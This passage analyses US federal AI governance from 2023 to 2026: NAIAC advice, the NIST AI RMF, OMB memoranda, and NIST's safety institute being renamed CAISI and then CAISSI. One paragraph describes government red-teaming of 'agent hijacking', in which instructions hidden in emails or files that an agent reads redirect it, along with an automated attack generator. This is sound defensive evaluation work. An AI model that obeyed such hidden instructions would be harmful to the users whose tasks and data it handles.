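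The provision on minimum practices mattered most for agencies. The order's examples of these practices were public consultation, checks on data quality, action against discrimination, notice that AI is in use, continuous monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. An agency could do all of these without consulting the AI RMF.

OMB issued rules implementing the order on 28 March 2024, the order's 150-day deadline. OMB director Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known as M-24-10, gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to AI that affects rights or safety, or to stop using it, though extensions and waivers were available. The practices included an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions and independent evaluation. OMB encouraged agencies to draw on the AI RMF for additional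 practices where appropriate, but did not require them to use it.

OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to 208 public comments, reflects the same position. Some commenters wanted each agency's compliance plan to name the officer responsible for every part. OMB refused, but said agencies were "encouraged to capture such information internally", in line with the AI RMF. It also would not commit to cutting the budgets of agencies that broke the rules. It did tighten the waivers by requiring each agency's Chief AI Officer to recertify them every year and publish a summary.

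NIST released its Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework, on 26 July 2024, the deadline. The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including false statements presented with confidence, leaks of personal data and help with weapons. It suggests just over 200 actions, each linked to a subcategory of the AI RMF. The committee had wanted this kind of adaptation in May 2023. But the profile is voluntary, like the framework, so its publication did not require agencies to do anything.

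### Did federal agencies adopt the framework?

NAIAC thought that federal agencies had adopted the framework, or at least that the executive order now required them to. In an impact statement of May 2024, it listed "Adopting the NIST AI Risk Management Framework across federal agencies" among its recommendations that the order had "operationalized". The *Year-Two Insights Report*, also from May 2024, put the proposal for a three-agency pilot next to the order and claimed that the order called on a range of agencies, including Homeland Security and Commerce, to adopt the framework.

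The order's wording doesn't support this. It required Homeland Security to put the framework into guidelines for private operators and Commerce to write a companion to it, but neither task amounts to adopting the framework for the department's own AI. Biden never ordered the three-agency pilot, and the committee cited no agency that had carried one out.

The best argument for the impact statement is that OMB's minimum practices came partly from the AI RMF. Industrial Cyber's *White House issues policy on AI risk mitigation and benefits* reported that the policy "builds on" both the framework and the Blueprint. Some of the framework's ideas therefore arguably became compulsory for some government uses of AI.

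| What the committee asked for | What the order or OMB required | What had happened by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot of the AI RMF in at least three agencies | Nothing | No pilot |
| Use of the AI RMF or similar processes in all agencies | Minimum practices, partly derived from it, for AI that affects rights or safety | OMB had set the practices and agencies had published compliance plans |
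| A senior AI official in each department | A Chief AI Officer in each agency | Agencies had named officers, many of them existing chief information officers |
| Guidance favoring contractors that use the AI RMF or a similar framework | Contracts in line with OMB's rules on AI | OMB had issued a separate purchasing memorandum, M-24-18 |
| Steady funding for NIST's AI work | New tasks for NIST, subject to Congress providing money | Up to $10 million for the institute |

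There is little evidence from the agencies themselves. The Small Business Administration, for example, published its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), but an agency could comply with the memorandum without using the AI RMF as a whole. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that agencies had met all 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements that it examined, but these did not include adopting the AI RMF.

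It is harder to judge how much of this the committee caused. The Chief AI Officers closely match its advice, so some influence is plausible. But the order gave those officers duties that already existed under a December 2020 executive order, and two laws, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, already required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The October 2023 papers came out the same month as the order, probably too late to change it much, although the White House could have heard the committee's earlier discussions.

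The institute is a clearer case of too much credit. The year-two report said that the White House had "now" implemented the December recommendation. But the institute had existed since November, and in December the committee had asked for the money and staff to make it effective.

### Bills to make the framework mandatory

Senators Jerry Moran, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in November 2023, days after the order. Under the bill, NIST would have written guidance on how agencies should apply the AI RMF. OMB would then have required agencies to build the framework into their management of AI risk, where before they had only been encouraged to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Zach Nunn led a bipartisan House version in January 2024.

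The bill went further than the committee's three-agency pilot, since it would have applied the framework across the government without a trial first. A law would also have been harder for a new president to undo than an executive order. But agencies would still have set their own risk tolerance, so they would also have needed the committee's advice on civil rights. Neither chamber voted on the bill, and both versions lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

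Another bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given the safety institute a basis in law but would not have required agencies to use the AI RMF. Its sponsors cited the committee's work as a foundation, which pleased the committee. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress without a vote in the full Senate.

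## The committee and the framework under the second Trump administration, 2025 to December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Eight days later, NAIAC approved a draft report advising his administration. A working group had begun the report in late 2024. The agenda from NAIAC (2025) allotted 50 minutes to debate and vote on the report, a short time for ten policy areas ranging from health care to policing. Miriam Vogel, still the chair, praised the administration for taking up AI so early and said the recommendations should start a conversation with its officials, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*.

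### What the committee asked for in January 2025

The draft, *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*, draws heavily on Trump's own record. Its footnotes tie the committee's priorities to executive orders from his first term, and NAIAC credits him with signing the National AI Initiative Act on 20 December 2019. The act became law more than a year later, over his veto. The committee had worked only under Biden and had taken credit for parts of his executive order, and it now had to win over the president who had just revoked that order.

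One of the committee's requests was an AI RMF profile for education, which the Department of Education would write with NIST, advised by teachers, administrators and students. The department could publish it with "myth-buster" guides for families. The committee also suggested block grants to help states use AI tools that complied with the profile. Grants would give schools and vendors a reason to follow it, but someone would have to define "complied", because the framework has no pass mark. In March 2025 Trump ordered his education secretary to start closing the department, which made it an unlikely co-author. NIST's framework page lists no education profile. The nearest thing is a series of virtual roundtables on barriers to AI adoption in education, health care and finance, which NIST organized with the White House science office, according to NIST slides (2026).

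The committee also wanted a shared system for evaluating AI models, patterned on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets many agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. NAIAC argued that agencies differ widely in their capacity to adopt AI, and that a common approach would be faster and safer than leaving each to work alone. It suggested using important public services, such as applying for veterans' benefits or filing taxes, as benchmarks.

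The analogy with cloud services is limited. A cloud service's encryption depends little on which agency buys it, but whether the invented hiring tool treats two groups alike depends on who applies and for what job. An agency that relied on a shared approval could therefore miss a ratio of 0.6 among its own applicants. Benchmarks drawn from real government tasks would help, but agencies would still need the in-domain testing that the committee had recommended in October 2023.

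NAIAC asked the administration to "authorize and increase funding" for the AI Safety Institute. The bill to establish the institute in law had lapsed earlier that month. A statute would have made the institute harder to close or repurpose, but only Congress could pass one or appropriate more money, so the President could do little more than ask Congress to act.

The committee had also changed its case for funding. In May 2023 it had argued that testbeds would make the AI RMF work. Now it argued that without safety benchmarks the AI market would "struggle due to lack of trust by investors and end users". To show that the institute was too small, it compared the institute's budget of about $10 million with roughly $290 billion of venture capital investment in AI over five years. That figure weakens the argument about trust, since investors had put in the $290 billion before such benchmarks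 existed. It is also little help in estimating what testing costs. The committee's earlier comparison with Britain's £100 million institute was more useful.

| Subject | May 2023 report | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Use by agencies | Pilot in at least three agencies, then wider use | No pilot; enforceable federal guidelines that build on the AI RMF, the Blueprint and Trump's 2020 order |
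| Contractors | Guidance favoring firms that use the AI RMF or something similar | Shared evaluation of AI models |
| Profiles | General support for writing them | A profile for education |
| Money | "Adequate" funding for NIST, no sum | "Significant increase" for the institute, no sum |
| Work abroad | Spread the AI RMF to make foreign compliance easier | The same request, citing the 2023 report |

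The draft also leaves out the October 2023 advice that agencies set their risk tolerance so as not to violate civil rights. It still calls for overseeing federal AI and mitigating its bias, and it cites the Blueprint by name, even though the report was for President Trump.

A final version does not seem to have been published. In March 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* reported that the finished text would go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, then to the White House, with publication due before the end of the month. Digital Government Hub, a library of public-sector technology papers, has only the draft under the committee's name. It is therefore unclear whether the President received or considered the report.

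### A committee with no meetings scheduled

The committee still exists in law. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated on 22 July 2026, lists no upcoming meetings and says updates will be provided "as they become available". NIST still accepts nominations, including self-nominations, for the committee and its law enforcement subcommittee. It has also added that members may have to advise on topics from the AI Action Plan, such as AI infrastructure and diplomacy.

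The page doesn't name the members, and anyone who wants a list has to email NIST. The first members' terms would have ended in spring 2025 unless the Commerce Secretary renewed them, so an outsider can't tell how many members the committee has or whether it could hold a vote. The transition report might have met the committee's duty to report every three years, but only if it reached the President and Congress.

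Meanwhile, the government has taken advice on AI elsewhere. In March 2026, NIST presented its AI work to the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which advises the agency on its own programs, and asked which AI topics it had missed. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. A task force led by a serving official can coordinate agencies more easily than NAIAC could, but it is a poor substitute for outside experts who debate in public and can tell the government what it would rather not hear.

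### The order to edit the framework

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST. One recommendation was that the agency revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

The plan listed this instruction under the protection of free speech and American values, on the grounds that government policy should not interfere with free expression and that AI bought by agencies should reflect the truth rather than a social agenda.

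How much of the framework the instruction affects depends on how broadly NIST reads it. The third category under Govern prioritizes "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in the workforce that manages AI risk, and one of its subcategories calls for diverse teams. MEASURE 2.12 asks organizations to assess the environmental impact of training and running a model. Misinformation comes up mainly in the Generative AI Profile, which lists threats to "information integrity" among its 12 risks. NIST could read the instruction narrowly and delete only a few phrases, or read it broadly and remove whole subcategories, which might also change how the framework treats fairness. However, the instruction doesn't mention bias or discrimination, and employment law would apply to the hypothetical hiring tool whatever NIST deleted.

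There is a reasonable case for some editing, because people disagree about what counts as misinformation and a voluntary guide is less useful if half the country regards it as partisan. But the framework works by getting organizations to identify risks before they cause harm. A company whose chatbot gives voters the wrong election date has a problem whatever NIST calls it, and a small firm that relies on NIST's list might not check for such errors if the item is removed.

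The process behind the change is probably a more serious problem than the deletions, which may matter little in practice because organizations can still map any risk they like. NIST had consulted widely on version 1.0, but this time the White House decided what to delete before consulting anyone. Foreign governments have less reason to base their rules on a text that could change with each American president, and NAIAC had wanted them to do so.

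NIST has been slow to finish revising the framework. In March 2026 it listed the revision as work still to be done. Its framework page still includes the line "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised", and NIST warns readers of the web version that the pages may change. Some vendors advertise guides to a published "AI RMF 2.0", but NIST does not appear to have released one. Deleting a few phrases would not take 16 months, so NIST may be planning a larger revision, or it may have had more urgent work.

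NIST continues to extend the framework through profiles. On 7 April 2026, it published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will point operators to specific practices to consider when they use AI. A concept note comes before a draft, so operators can't apply the profile yet. NIST is also working on a "Cyber AI Profile", which adapts its older Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI RMF.

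### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Early in 2025, the AI Safety Institute was absent from the Paris AI summit and narrowly escaped deep cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June the Commerce Department instead renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's acting director announced the change to the agency's advisers in Burkhardt (2025), *NIST Announcements*.

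In late May 2026 NIST also dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name, The National (2026) reported. It became the NIST AI Consortium, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and NIST said the new name suited its wider goals of AI innovation and adoption.

Much of the technical work continued. By March 2026, CAISI had agreements with three leading AI developers for access to their models. It could set aside the companies' terms of service to attack the models and look for weaknesses. It led a task force on national security testing that included the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

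One CAISI project comes close to the testbeds that NAIAC requested in 2023. CAISI built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files generated by language models. It used the copy to study "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent follow them. CAISI then built a system that generates attacks, keeps the ones that work best and improves on them. It concluded that standard security benchmarks often make models look more robust against adaptive attackers than they are. The system also lets CAISI compare models under the same conditions, and CAISI found Chinese models much more vulnerable than American ones.

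NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which wrote the AI RMF, does its own testing. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

The center's priorities are much narrower than the committee wanted, though. In 2024 NAIAC had asked for evaluation standards that covered everything from discrimination to weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the center under its newest name, limits the center's national security evaluations to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It does not mention bias or civil rights. The center must also assess rival countries' systems, and has evaluated DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company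 Z.ai.

NAIAC had wanted the AI RMF to help regulators in different countries cooperate. CAISI is now supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of international standards. Both approaches would help American exporters, but the second gives other countries less reason to cooperate.

### Money and staff

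The National AI Initiative Act authorized money for NIST's AI work only through fiscal year 2025, for which it authorized $93.7 million. The institute's $10 million was about a ninth of that, but the two amounts aren't directly comparable because the authorization also covers research and standards outside the institute.

The funding increase that NAIAC requested in January 2025 to build capacity did not come quickly. In March, Congress funded the rest of fiscal year 2025 largely at 2024 levels. In May, the White House proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by $325 million in fiscal year 2026, but Congress did not adopt the cut.

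Evidence on staffing is thin. Burkhardt's June 2025 presentation listed seven people in new leadership roles, six of them acting, and Burkhardt was also acting director. That suggests some instability at the top of the agency, but it doesn't show how many AI specialists NIST had lost or kept. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

### OMB's new rules and the states

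OMB replaced the Biden administration's two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. M-25-21 merged the categories for AI that affects rights or safety into one "high-impact" category and gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to it. These include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The hypothetical hiring tool would probably qualify as high-impact, because the definition covers access to employment. Agencies kept their Chief AI Officers.

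More of the Biden-era system survived than the revocation of Biden's order might suggest, including practices that overlap with the AI RMF. But OMB still did not require agencies to use the framework, and M-25-22 did not require contractors to use it. The purchasing rules put more weight on competition, avoiding dependence on one vendor, and buying American.

OMB did attach a different condition in December 2025, when it told agencies in M-26-04 to write contract terms requiring the language models they buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The committee had suggested using federal contracts to influence AI companies, and the administration did so for a different purpose.

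Some state laws give companies a more direct reason to use NIST's guidance. Under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as originally passed, offered a similar defense based on the AI RMF. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a risk management policy for certain AI systems that control critical infrastructure, and the policy must take frameworks such as NIST's into account.

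These laws give NIST's voluntary documents a legal value that Congress never gave them, which makes the federal revision matter more. Texas's law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so federal deletions could make a legal defense easier to establish there without a vote by the state legislature. The incentives may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He criticized Colorado's law in the order.

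### Why NIST now writes "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House argued that the older term no longer adequately described what the technology could do.

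The order uses "superintelligence" much more loosely than researchers do, who usually reserve it for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. NIST explains on its computer security site that SI covers whatever the United States Code already calls artificial intelligence, a definition that comes from the National AI Initiative Act. The invented hiring tool is therefore "super intelligence" for federal purposes, even if it only ranks application forms.

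NIST's *Super intelligence* says the agency is updating its communications as directed. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine learning systems. CAISSI is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about "SI-driven uplift", meaning how much these systems add to what people can do. The change in terminology is incomplete. NIST's page on super intelligence still links to blog posts about AI, and Giella found both "AI" and "super intelligence" in use at the State and Energy Departments.

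The AI RMF changes little for now, because existing laws, regulations, contracts and published documents keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). But a revised framework would presumably use the new term, perhaps in its title, while companies, foreign governments and international standards bodies keep using "AI". Wiley warned that federal terminology could diverge in this way from state laws and compliance programs. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

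The definition could also change. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition of super intelligence. Wiley expects the proposals to affect the National AI Initiative Act and the laws that authorize NIST's AI work. A definition limited to the most advanced models could leave ordinary tools such as hiring software outside the act's scope. Congress would have to agree to the change. Representative Ted Lieu, who had led the House bill to make the AI RMF mandatory for agencies, said in early December that Congress would not adopt the term except for models at or near genuine superintelligence.
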